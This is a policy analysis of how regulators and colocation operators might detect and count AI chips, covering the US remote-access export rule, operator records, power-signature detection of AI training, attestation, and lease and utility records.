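Sales, export and import records concern where chips are, but the US government has recently become more interested in who uses them. For years it limited sales of AI chips to Chinese companies but didn't stop them from renting the same chips abroad, so a company that couldn't buy H100s could rent them from a GPU cloud in Malaysia. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules didn't cover providing cloud computing. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

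BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows the gap. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The rule requires a licence to export AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to computing for companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, is exempt.

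The rule measures significance in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s. At Pilz and Heim's rate, that many chips would need just under 1 MW. Many of JLL's enterprise customers rent that much capacity, so the rule covers deployments small enough to be found in ordinary colocation.

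A company can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up chips across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single system. If a GPU cloud rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in one leased hall and 400 in another, neither hall is over the threshold, but together they are if the cloud links them. Each landlord would see at most half of this arrangement. The rule also covers American chips in foreign-made servers, so a company can't escape it by having servers assembled abroad.

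#### Who needs the licence, and what they must know

At first, the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, and it applies only if that party has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use them. American export rules define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and a regulator can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on whether companies in the restricted countries own them directly or indirectly.

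The duty to obtain a licence can also arise after the chips are installed. Suppose a GPU cloud in Malaysia installs 1,000 H100s for local customers and rents them all to a Chinese company a year later. No chip has moved, but under American export rules a change in an item's use or user can count as a transfer. According to BIS, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must then obtain the licence.

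A landlord that owns no chips might count as an "operator", as it might under many of the laws that try to name a declarant. But the phrase ends with the party "making the transfer", which suggests that the duty belongs to whoever changes how the chips are used. In this example that is the GPU cloud, since the landlord only keeps supplying electricity. The landlord therefore probably doesn't need a licence, although BIS doesn't say so explicitly. BIS was clearer in an earlier approval scheme for data centres, which the new rule formally abolishes. There it told the chips' owner to apply, after noting that other companies might own the building or provide its security.

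General Prohibition Ten may also apply to landlords that own no chips. It forbids anyone to store or service a controlled item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. A landlord that found out its tenant was renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence might therefore be taking a risk by keeping the chips switched on. This gives landlords a motive not to ask questions, but the rules define knowledge broadly, so a landlord that ignores obvious warning signs may still count as knowing.

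#### The guidance on "bona fide operators"

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, addresses part of this worry. It covers companies that acquire chips outright, such as a Chinese company that rents a cage in Singapore and fills it with its own H100s. The guidance confirms that exporters have needed a licence to supply such companies since November 2023, even if the recipient is outside China.

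Some data centres already had chips of this kind. Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" whose activities are otherwise consistent with the export rules don't have to stop the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of these chips until further notice. Storage and servicing are close to what a colocation landlord provides, so the guidance is presumably meant for landlords too. But Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that the guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator. A landlord that asked its tenant no questions can't be sure it qualifies. The reassurance also covers only what operators might have to do because of the May guidance, so it may not protect a landlord from the November rule.

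#### How much the rule adds to the record

The rule will produce some new information about where chips are. Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents can receive chips there without a licence, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The US government should therefore get either an application or a report for most legal shipments to these five countries. If BIS asked for the building's address each time, it would have the start of a chip registry for some of the places where it most needs one.

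Elsewhere, the rule has the same limitation as other know-your-customer rules. A data centre in Norway with 5,000 H100s has to check that it has no Chinese customers, but if it has none, it may never have to tell BIS that the chips are there.

The first test will come from data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold. BIS gives them 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, and the companies have a decent argument based on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. The applications may also give an early answer to the question about landlords, since someone has to decide who applies for a leased building.

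## How much an operator can observe without asking the tenant

It is reasonable to make operators vouch for a whole building if they can spot undeclared chips themselves. Otherwise, they can only pass on what their tenants say. Supporters of operator declarations point to the meters, doors and loading docks that operators control, while the Uptime Institute holds that colocation operators cannot check the server figures tenants give them. But Uptime was writing about a benchmark score, and a rough count of AI chips is easier to guess from outside.

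### What the operator's own records reveal

The operator's first clue is the service order, which normally states how many racks the tenant wants, how much power each needs and which network connections to install. The operator sells these things, so it doesn't need to ask which machines will go in the racks. Morgan Lewis advises both sides to agree on any limits on raising the power density later, so a tenant that starts at 5 kW a rack and wants 40 kW usually has to ask the operator. That request suggests AI hardware, though a firm running scientific simulations might also make it.

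*Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) explains that operators also meter each tenant's power use. This matters because operators commonly sell about 120% of the power capacity they have built and count on tenants not to peak together. In one example from the paper, four tenants share 200 kW that the operator has sold as 240 kW. To reduce the risk of overload, contracts typically limit a tenant's normal use to about 80% of what it has reserved, and the operator can cut off power to a tenant that ignores the limit or evict it.

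An operator that watches power this closely would notice if a rack went from 3 kW to 10 kW. It still wouldn't know why, because eight H100s draw about as much as 20 ordinary servers at 500 W each. A constant load doesn't show that the rack is training AI either, since cryptocurrency mining can also run day and night.

Measuring a tenant's heat adds little to measuring its power use, because almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. The type of cooling is a much better clue to AI hardware, because some AI racks can't run on air cooling.

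Operators can also learn from deliveries. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg and is about 36 cm tall, whereas one or two people can lift an ordinary server. Loading dock staff would notice 20 of these servers arriving in crates, but they might not know what was inside, because large storage systems are also heavy and the operator may have no right to open a tenant's crate.

Access logs record who entered and when. Cameras usually cover the doors and aisles, so they might show a crate going into a cage but not which server was in the crate. In retail colocation, many cages have mesh walls, and a technician who knows AI hardware could recognise an eight-chip server while walking past. A tenant that wants privacy can ask for solid panels.

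The most direct evidence comes from technicians' repair tickets. If a tenant asks the operator's staff to replace a faulty H100, the ticket includes the chip's name. Operators could search their old tickets for declarable chips in an afternoon. But this would only find tenants who use the operator's technicians, and a tenant hiding its chips would send its own engineers.

The operator also usually installs the cables, called cross-connects, that link a cage to telecoms companies and other tenants, and charges for each one. It therefore knows where those cables go, but encryption normally stops it from reading the traffic. The number of cables is a poor guide to the number of chips. A training cluster exchanges most of its data inside the cage, while a video-streaming company with no AI chips may need far more outside capacity.

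### What contracts let operators inspect

Colocation contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to say how many require tenants to list their equipment. Equinix had to issue a special mandate to get server figures from its tenants for the EU scheme, which suggests that its ordinary contracts and orders didn't supply them. Even where a contract includes a list, the list may soon be out of date.

Operators generally keep a right to enter a tenant's space for maintenance and emergencies, but that is different from a right to count the machines. Morgan Lewis tells companies to define access controls, monitoring and audit rights in the contract. Often it is the tenant who audits the operator, as when a bank checks whether its landlord's security is good enough.

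When operators inspect tenants' equipment, they don't take it apart. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, write that tenants face stricter inspection than public cloud customers, but that an operator wouldn't open the power supplies in tenants' servers on a routine visit because that would be too intrusive. An honest tenant's H100 server is easy to identify from its label, but someone would have to open the case to catch a tenant that had put H100s in a plain one.

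Operators can't log in to the machines either. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes colocation companies as responsible only for power and networking, with customers in full control of the software. The operator does have physical access, which Liu and colleagues treat as a danger to customers because a malicious operator could install a device inside a server to read its memory. They suggest developing tamper-proof cages that wipe the data, or even destroy the server, if someone breaks in. Such cages would protect tenants' secrets, but a surprise inspection that forced one open would also destroy the data or the server.

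Retail operators can generally observe more than wholesale ones because their own staff run the loading dock, meter the circuits and walk past the cages every day. But they have many more tenants to watch, and most are small enough for a few AI servers to go unnoticed.

A wholesale tenant may run its own security and receive its own deliveries, so the landlord might not enter the hall for months. But the landlord had to design or approve the hall's power and cooling. If a tenant asks for 10 MW of liquid cooling, the landlord can be fairly sure that the tenant plans to install AI chips, even without knowing how many or which model.

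### Dense racks and ordinary-looking ones

In the Uptime Institute's 2024 survey of operators, the average rack drew less than 8 kW, and most sites had no rack above 30 kW.

| Contents of one rack | Power | AI chips | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rack in the 2024 survey | Under 8 kW | Usually none | Air |
| One eight-chip H100 server | About 10 kW | 8 | Air |
| Four eight-chip H100 servers | About 40 kW | 32 | Air, with a strong airflow |
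| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | About 120 kW | 72 | Mostly liquid |

The NVL72, which Nvidia announced in 2024, is a complete rack of 72 chips that work as one machine. It weighs well over a tonne and needs coolant pipes. In a shared building, the operator would have to check that the floor could bear the weight, bring in much heavier power cables and connect the pipes. It could hardly do this without learning what the rack was, so an operator that claimed not to know about the densest AI hardware in its building would be hard to believe.

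Eight-chip servers are much easier to overlook. A tenant could rent 20 racks and put only one server in each. It would have 160 H100s, but no rack would draw more than about 10 kW. The servers would fit in five racks at four to a rack, but the rent on the 15 extra racks would be small compared with the roughly $5 million that the servers cost in 2025.

This trick also works with newer chips. Nvidia's standard eight-chip server for the B200, a successor to the H100, draws about 14 kW and is still air-cooled. It would stand out a little more, but many ordinary buildings could house it.

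Spreading the servers out hides a large cluster less well. A tenant who did this with 1,500 H100s would need 188 racks and almost 2 MW, so the operator would know it was a major customer but might still believe the racks held ordinary servers. If the chips were training a model together, though, each server would need several very fast links to the others, and someone walking past a mesh cage might notice the thick bundles of fibre between racks.

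### Reading a neighbour's power use

Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and their colleagues have shown that even a tenant with no access to the operator's meters can estimate how much power its neighbours use. They were studying sabotage, in which a tenant raises its own power use when its neighbours' use is high, to overload the shared supply. Their methods also show what someone can learn about a tenant from outside its locked cage.

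In the 2017 study, the spying tenant measured the temperature of the air entering its own servers. Some of the hot air from other racks drifts a few metres before the cooling system removes it, so warmer intake air suggests that the neighbours are busy. A statistical model estimated power use from these temperatures. In tests based on recorded power use, the tenant identified 54% of the moments when an attack could have caused an overload, and 53% of its attempts were well timed. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used the noise of the neighbours' cooling fans instead.

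Islam and Ren's 2018 method was more accurate. The power supply in a modern server switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second, which leaves a faint ripple in the voltage of the shared power line. The ripple gets stronger as the server uses more power. A coin-sized sensor hidden in the spying tenant's server could detect the ripple, and its estimates had a correlation of over 0.9 with the neighbours' actual power use. They tested the method on a small prototype of a site with a few servers per tenant, though the paper also extends it to the power systems of larger buildings.

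An operator doesn't need any of this, because it can read its own meters. But if a rival in the next cage can estimate a tenant's power use, the tenant can't reasonably claim that giving a regulator the same figure would expose a well-kept secret. The studies estimated only the amount of power, however, and didn't try to identify the machines using it.

### Telling training from inference

AI training leaves a more distinctive trace in power use. In each step of a large training run, which usually takes about a second, all the chips draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes thousands of GPUs raising and lowering their power together. At the largest sites, the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control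 for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026).

Inference, running a trained model to answer requests, usually has no such pulse because requests arrive independently. *Rented Oscillations* (2026), which models the power use of a multi-tenant data centre, treats the combined load of many inference jobs and ordinary computing as nearly constant. If that is right, one tenant's training could stand out even in a building that also hosts those other workloads.

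To notice the power pulses from AI training, an operator would need a meter that takes readings often enough. Billing requires a reading only every few minutes, and the pulses average out over that time. At hourly resolution, training looks like a large, steady industrial load (*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, 2026), while inference varies with demand.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to find the pulse from a single meter on a building's supply. The pulse is hard to find because it keeps changing pace, for example when one slow chip holds up the rest. Their program splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, finds the frequencies that stand out in each, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. It detected at least 96% of training runs, with false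 alarms in 1% of the cases where inference had replaced the main training run.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over one second, the program detected only 32% of runs.

These results come entirely from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they designed the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real power readings. The simulated site was also easier to monitor than a colocation building, because one job had 90% of the computing power. They still detected every run when they lowered this share to 20%, but a tenant with 1,500 H100s in a 20 MW building would account for only about 9%. The operator could avoid this problem by putting the fast meter on the tenant's own circuits, which it can do without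 entering the cage.

Smaller tenants would probably still be harder to detect, since the deep dips in power come from many chips waiting for each other. When the researchers trained a model on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, its power fluctuated by only about 0.4%.

A tenant that knew about the meter could also try to hide the pulse by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still revealed 87% of those runs. In a small test with real training, this kind of hiding took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

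A battery that smoothed the load could hide training more cheaply, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test one. Nvidia already builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks to protect the grid from swings in load, so some tenants may weaken the pulse without meaning to hide anything. False alarms are also possible, because some inference jobs run in regular batches and non-AI programs can have a similar rhythm.

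A chip declaration doesn't need to distinguish training from inference. But if a tenant had declared that it had no AI chips and the power draw on its circuits pulsed once a second, a regulator would have good reason to inspect the cage. A tenant running a chatbot on hidden chips would probably not produce this pattern.

#### Sensors inside the server

Sensors closer to the chip have given more detailed results. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their program first classified the work as AI or non-AI, then as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it.

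They then disguised the training in four ways. The hardest to detect was making small updates to the model between long stretches of inference, which the program caught between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect a brief dip in power at each update raised this to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The method identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A GPU cloud could use it to watch its customers, but a colocation landlord couldn't, because the readings go to software that the tenant controls, and the tenant could fake them unless the hardware prevented it.

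Another approach is to record a tenant's permitted work and raise an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small language model. The system caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

But the system depends on calibration recordings that contain only permitted work. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings made the system miss one kind of hidden training completely. The system's later behaviour on permitted work would not have alerted the inspector.

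These three methods need a probe inside the tenant's server or access to its software, so an operator can't use them without the tenant's cooperation. They are also designed for chips that somebody already knows about, and a tenant that denies having a server won't let anyone attach a probe to it.

#### What stays hidden

Even with a good power signal, the operator can't tell which model the tenant is training or what it is for, because a weather model and a chatbot can produce similar pulses. Nor can the operator use the signal to identify a customer who is using the chips from another country, which is what the American rule of November 2026 is about. The amount of computing is also hard to measure, because the energy needed for each calculation varies so much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak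 limit on how much hidden work a chip could have done.

Background knowledge about a tenant helps an operator infer what it runs. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes how a spying tenant that knew when its target usually ran jobs could use a coarse signal from a shared energy scheme to guess whether the jobs were training or inference. Operators often have this kind of knowledge from sales meetings, press releases and meters. If a tenant advertises itself as a GPU cloud, for example, the operator knows it has GPUs without analysing its power use.

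### What attestation and network monitoring could add

A cooperative tenant could prove much more than the operator can observe. One way is attestation, the secret-key test that a dummy server would fail. In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne explained that attestation can already show that a device is a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Confidential computing, which runs programs in a sealed part of the chip, can also prove which code is running there.

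The tenant would have to switch on the chips' attestation features, let the regulator's software contact the chips, and agree which facts to disclose. Attestation would then be good evidence that the chips on the tenant's declaration exist. It would not reveal chips the tenant leaves out, because the software would get no response from a hidden chip. Aarne proposed combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check, and the landlord could help with these. Aarne also said that these technologies existed only as a patchwork, without the precise standards a law would need.

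An inspector could detect undeclared work by monitoring the data an AI cluster sends out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The device computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data that passes through. The inspector keeps only the fingerprints, while the company running the cluster keeps the data. Later, the inspector can pick a fingerprint and demand the matching data, which a secure facility compares with the declared work.

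The inspector only needs to check a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of them are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. But the company has to store all the data for as long as the agreement requires, and someone has to watch the site to make sure no other cable or device carries data out. Even then, someone could run undeclared work, though the device is meant to make it hard to get the results out.

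Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for sites with around 100,000 AI chips, and it would suit a shared building poorly. It is easiest to install just after the point where incoming data is decrypted, which in colocation is usually on the tenant's own equipment. Each AI tenant would therefore need a device in its cage. A single device on the building's external link would collect fingerprints of other tenants' encrypted traffic, including a bank's, and would miss traffic on any cable running directly between cages. The device could work with encrypted data, but only if tenants kept their encryption keys and handed them over later.

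An operator could more easily limit how much data leaves a cage. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of chips, for example 128, communicate freely with each other but giving the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough for answering text requests but far too slow for joining an efficient training run elsewhere. The operator of a colocation building often installs the outside connections, so it could enforce the limit without reading any data. It would still have to know which cages held AI chips.

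### Why operators may prefer not to know

Operators could already learn more than they do, but they have reasons not to. One is liability. American export rules, for example, make it risky for a landlord to learn of a tenant's violation. An operator that inspects a cage and misses 200 chips may also look careless, while one that never promised to inspect can say that it wasn't its job. A law that punished operators only for what they knew would encourage them not to look. Requiring a few specific checks would be fairer, because an operator that did them all would not be punished if a tenant fooled it.

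Privacy is also part of what operators sell. A bank or cloud company puts its machines in an operator's building on the understanding that the operator's staff will leave them alone. Searching repair tickets and camera footage for signs of AI chips might breach a confidentiality clause, and it would annoy some customers.

The third reason is that a big tenant who disliked the questions could move to a competitor that didn't ask them. Legally requiring every operator to ask them would mostly prevent this within a country, but tenants could still move abroad.

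Operators do have some commercial reason to find out what tenants install. Morgan Lewis notes that operators often run credit checks on customers and may demand deposits, and that the high value of GPUs makes a bankruptcy riskier for both sides. An operator owed six months' rent has an interest in what is in the cage. But this interest mostly concerns tenants who might not pay, and a well-funded tenant with hidden chips would pay on time.

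### A test that could settle the question

No study appears to have measured how well colocation operators can spot AI chips, although one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have a neutral team count the chips of consenting tenants in, say, 20 retail and wholesale buildings. They would also set up their own cages under the names of unfamiliar companies. Some of these would hold 8, 40 or 200 H100s, spread out to look ordinary, and others would hold non-AI servers that drew the same amount of power. The operators' managers would have to consent, but the staff on site wouldn't know which cages were part of the test.

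The staff would estimate the number of AI chips in each cage three times. The first estimate would use only service orders and meter readings, the second would add deliveries, camera footage and repair tickets, and the third would follow a walk past the cages. Inspectors would then open the cages and count the chips. Comparing the estimates with the count would show how often operators are right and which records are worth requiring by law.

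If staff found AI chips in all 60 cages where researchers had hidden them, we could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5% of similar cages. With only ten cages, finding the chips in all of them would still be consistent with missing a quarter of similar cages.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to measure real training on many chips. Their study should show whether the pulse is as clear in practice as in the simulation, but it won't test whether an operator can tell a cage of H100s that are idle or serving a chatbot from a cage of ordinary servers.

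If operators found nearly every cage with 200 chips and rarely raised false alarms, a law could reasonably require them to vouch that no tenant had an undeclared installation of that size. I expect they would do well with liquid-cooled racks and badly with single servers spread across a large cage.

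## What lease records and power contracts add

A tenant that spreads its servers thinly across a large cage might fool the operator's staff, but it still has to sign a contract for the cage and pay for the electricity. Other companies, such as the landlord's bank and the power company, often hold records of both. A regulator could compare these records with tenants' declarations, without entering any building, to find tenants that seem to have declared too few chips.

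### What an AI lease contains

At least one large AI lease is mostly public. In August 2025 CoreWeave leased a building in Ellendale, North Dakota, from Applied Digital, a publicly traded data centre company. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, includes the lease, though the company blacked out the rent, the starting dates and some other terms.

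The building has six data halls, each with 25 MW for CoreWeave's machines, or 150 MW in all. The landlord measures this at the power distribution units, the cabinets that feed electricity to the racks, so the figure excludes cooling. CoreWeave pays rent on all the capacity it has reserved, used or not, and pays separately for the electricity the building consumes. The landlord's accounts should therefore show both the contracted capacity and the actual use.

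Some of the lease's terms suggest AI hardware. The landlord has to maintain liquid cooling systems, and the floor can bear 500 pounds per square foot, or about 2.4 tonnes per square metre. But the published text doesn't specify the number or model of chips. It allows CoreWeave to install and run "computer, switch and/or communications equipment", which would also describe a bank's servers. Applied Digital left out the lease's schedules, which may contain more detail, but has agreed to give them to the SEC on request.

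Smaller colocation contracts cover many of the same subjects. Morgan Lewis advises customers to settle how much power they are reserving, and whether they pay for that amount or for what they use. Contracts can run for up to a decade and should include a timetable for removing equipment at the end. The end date would be useful to a regulator because it shows when the tenant's chips will have to go somewhere else if the tenant doesn't renew.

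### Where a regulator could find leases

Securities filings are the easiest place to look, but only listed companies make them. They cover only contracts large enough to matter to investors, such as a 150 MW lease but not usually a 1 MW cage. They therefore work best for buildings whose main tenant is already well known.

Land registries cover private companies too. Either party to the CoreWeave lease may record the lease or a short summary in the local land records. American summaries typically name the parties, the property and the term, but leave out the power capacity. In England, tenants must register most leases of more than seven years, and anyone can buy a copy of the lease, although the parties can ask to have commercially sensitive passages left out.

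Retail tenants mostly don't appear in land registries, because their contracts are usually licences to use space rather than leases. CoreWeave's lease, for example, lets it bring in its own colocation customers but specifies that their agreements don't give them a lease.

Lenders often know more than public registries record. The Ellendale lease mentions a mortgage on which Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation acts for the lenders. The lease requires the landlord and the tenant each to sign, on request, a certificate that lenders and prospective buyers can rely on. Such certificates usually confirm that a lease is still in force and what its main terms are. A regulator with the power to question banks could use these certificates to check whether an operator's list of its big tenants is complete, but few banks would ask for one from every tenant with a couple of racks.

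Companies that lend money against the chips may have the most useful records. Landlords often give up any claim on a tenant's equipment so that the tenant's lenders can repossess it, as Applied Digital's subsidiary did with CoreWeave's. A lender that might have to repossess 5,000 GPUs will normally want a list of them. In the United States, the lender also files a public notice of its claim, but the notice may describe the property as broadly as "all assets", and the lender files it in the state where the borrower is incorporated, which may not be where the chips are. A regulator could use the notice mainly to find out which lender to ask.

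### Names that hide the user

Someone who searched the land records for Applied Digital might not find the building, because the landlord is APLD ELN-02 C LLC. That company leases the land from another company in the group, APLD HPC Holdings LLC, and the parent company guarantees the lease. This is a normal way to finance property, and tenants do the same.

The tenant named on a lease can also change. In March 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade*, the obligations for certain halls moved to a CoreWeave subsidiary, as part of changes to leases for 250 MW on the same campus. The move was meant to strengthen the credit behind the leases, and CoreWeave did not hide it. But a regulator matching leases to declarations by name would have found no declaration from the new tenant, and no lease for the company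 that had declared the hardware.

A tenant can conceal its identity by leasing through a shell company. A lease in the name of "Prairie Compute 7 LLC", for example, gives the regulator a company to write to but may not reveal who is paying the rent. The regulator would need to know who owns and controls the company, and the landlord may never have asked.

A landlord may also know a tenant's name but be unable to publish it. Applied Digital has leased 200 MW near Harwood, North Dakota, to a large American technology company for about 15 years, in a deal worth $5 billion. TechInformed reports that the chief executive couldn't name the tenant because of confidentiality terms, but said that Applied Digital's pool of tenants included Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Google. A law could require landlords to give a regulator the name despite such terms, without making it public.

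Subletting is harder to follow. If CoreWeave wants to sublet part of the Ellendale building, it generally needs the landlord's consent and has to supply the subtenant's name, address and accounts. The landlord can also ask who owns the subtenant, directly or indirectly, because ownership affects how rent is taxed in American property trusts. That information would be useful to a regulator. But CoreWeave doesn't need consent to let its own colocation customers install equipment there, so the landlord could have the full lease and still not know whose machines are in the halls. The lease also wouldn't identify customers who only rent CoreWeave's chips over the network.

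### What the power company knows

In a colocation building, the power company's customer is usually the operator. The contract gives the building's address and the most power it can draw, and the bills show how much it used. Tenants don't normally appear in either. In Ellendale, the landlord holds the electricity contract, though CoreWeave has the right to take it over if the power company agrees. Taking over the contract is practical for a tenant with a whole building, but it would make little sense for a bank with one cage, which would be buying electricity for all the other tenants too.

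The operator's submeters on the circuits feeding each tenant's racks measure that tenant's power use, which also appears on invoices based on the readings. If the tenant pays only for reserved power, the invoice may show just the contracted capacity, and the regulator would have to ask for the meter readings.

Submeter readings of a tenant's power use are fairly trustworthy, because a tenant would dispute a bill for power it hadn't used and an operator that recorded too little would lose revenue. The readings also have to be consistent with the power company's total for the building. An operator that helped a tenant hide its consumption would have to attribute the missing electricity to something else, such as another tenant or the cooling system.

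### Grid requests and official surveys

A developer that wants a large electricity supply has to request a grid connection, often years before the building opens. A regulator could use these requests as early notice of a future AI site, but the developer may not have found any tenants yet, and many of the projects are never built. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes new tariffs and other measures intended to screen out speculative projects.

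In Texas, power requests above 75 MW nearly tripled in 11 months, from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines accounted for more than 80% of the requests. The state responded with new rules for large users in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*. The committee's version required each applicant to tell the power company whether it was pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that might lead it to withdraw this one. Applicants could anonymise sensitive details, and the power company could share the information only with the state regulator and the grid operator.

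Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* reports that the state's utility commission voted in March 2026 to publish draft rules under this law for new loads of 75 MW or more. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* mentions a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $3.75 million for the smallest project covered. The fee should make requests more accurate, since developers will be less willing to ask for power they don't expect to need.

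Other parts of the United States are also gathering more information about large users. In July, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported on a plan by PJM, a grid operator, that could reduce power to large users in 13 states during shortages. Federal regulators have since approved a requirement for power companies to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). Pennsylvania has gone further in making information public. Its utility commission has ordered power companies to publish information on large connection requests and the progress of the related studies, according to PA Environment Daily (2026).

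These thresholds make sense for protecting the grid, but they are high for finding chips. A site just under 50 MW could hold close to 40,000 H100s at Pilz and Heim's rate.

In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a survey that would reach much smaller sites. It would collect annual figures from every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT load. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 1,400 and the cost at $1.16 million a year, or roughly $830 per respondent. The first survey would take place in 2027, after public comments close on 26 January.

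The proposal doesn't specify whether data centres would have to answer, but in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA's administrator called the agency's three voluntary pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. EIA launched the pilots in March, having identified 196 companies for them. The pilots include questions on electricity use, cooling and servers (EIA, 2026).

Even a mandatory survey would be of limited use for checking declarations, because the agency would publish only totals. The 2018 confidentiality law it relies on generally restricts individual answers to statistical purposes, so an AI regulator couldn't obtain one building's response to use against a tenant. Congress has separately passed a bill that would add computing sites to the agency's existing Form 861, according to 商傳媒. Power companies fill in that form, so it would probably describe buildings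 instead of tenants, as their contracts do.

Power company records can also miss electricity that a data centre generates itself. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that grid connection delays have led developers to plan their own gas-fired power plants. If all the gas plants announced for American data centres were built, they would emit the equivalent of 10% of the country's power sector emissions in 2025. McGinnis Lochridge's *Regulatory Considerations for Large Loads Co-Locating with Natural Gas Generation* explains that a user with on-site gas generation connects to the generator on the user's side of the grid connection point.

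A building that takes 5 MW from the grid and generates another 5 MW from gas could look half its real size in the power company's records. Gas bills or the plant's pollution permit might reveal the other half. The tenants' submeters would still be correct, because they measure the power reaching the racks wherever it comes from.

### From megawatts to chips

A tenant's power use puts a limit on how many AI chips it can run. The calculation is simple:

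maximum number of chips = IT load ÷ power per chip

The power per chip has to include a share of the power used by the server's processors, memory and fans. Nvidia's datasheet lists a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kW per chip. A tenant with 1 MW could therefore run at most about 784 H100s, close to Pilz and Heim's rate of 800 per MW. Koopmanschap and Barten round the power to 1 kW per chip, so they equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100s. At 1.275 kW per chip, 10 MW would run only about 7,840, which is a big difference for an agreement that counts chips.

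At this rate, the 150 MW in CoreWeave's lease would run about 118,000 H100s. The number would be lower because storage and network switches use some of that power.

If the regulator has only the power company's bill, it first has to subtract the power used by cooling and other building systems. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total power divided by its IT load. A building that draws 12 MW has an IT load of 10 MW if its PUE is 1.2, but only 8 MW if it is 1.5, so the limit could be anywhere between about 6,270 and 7,840 H100s. Submeters at the racks avoid this uncertainty.

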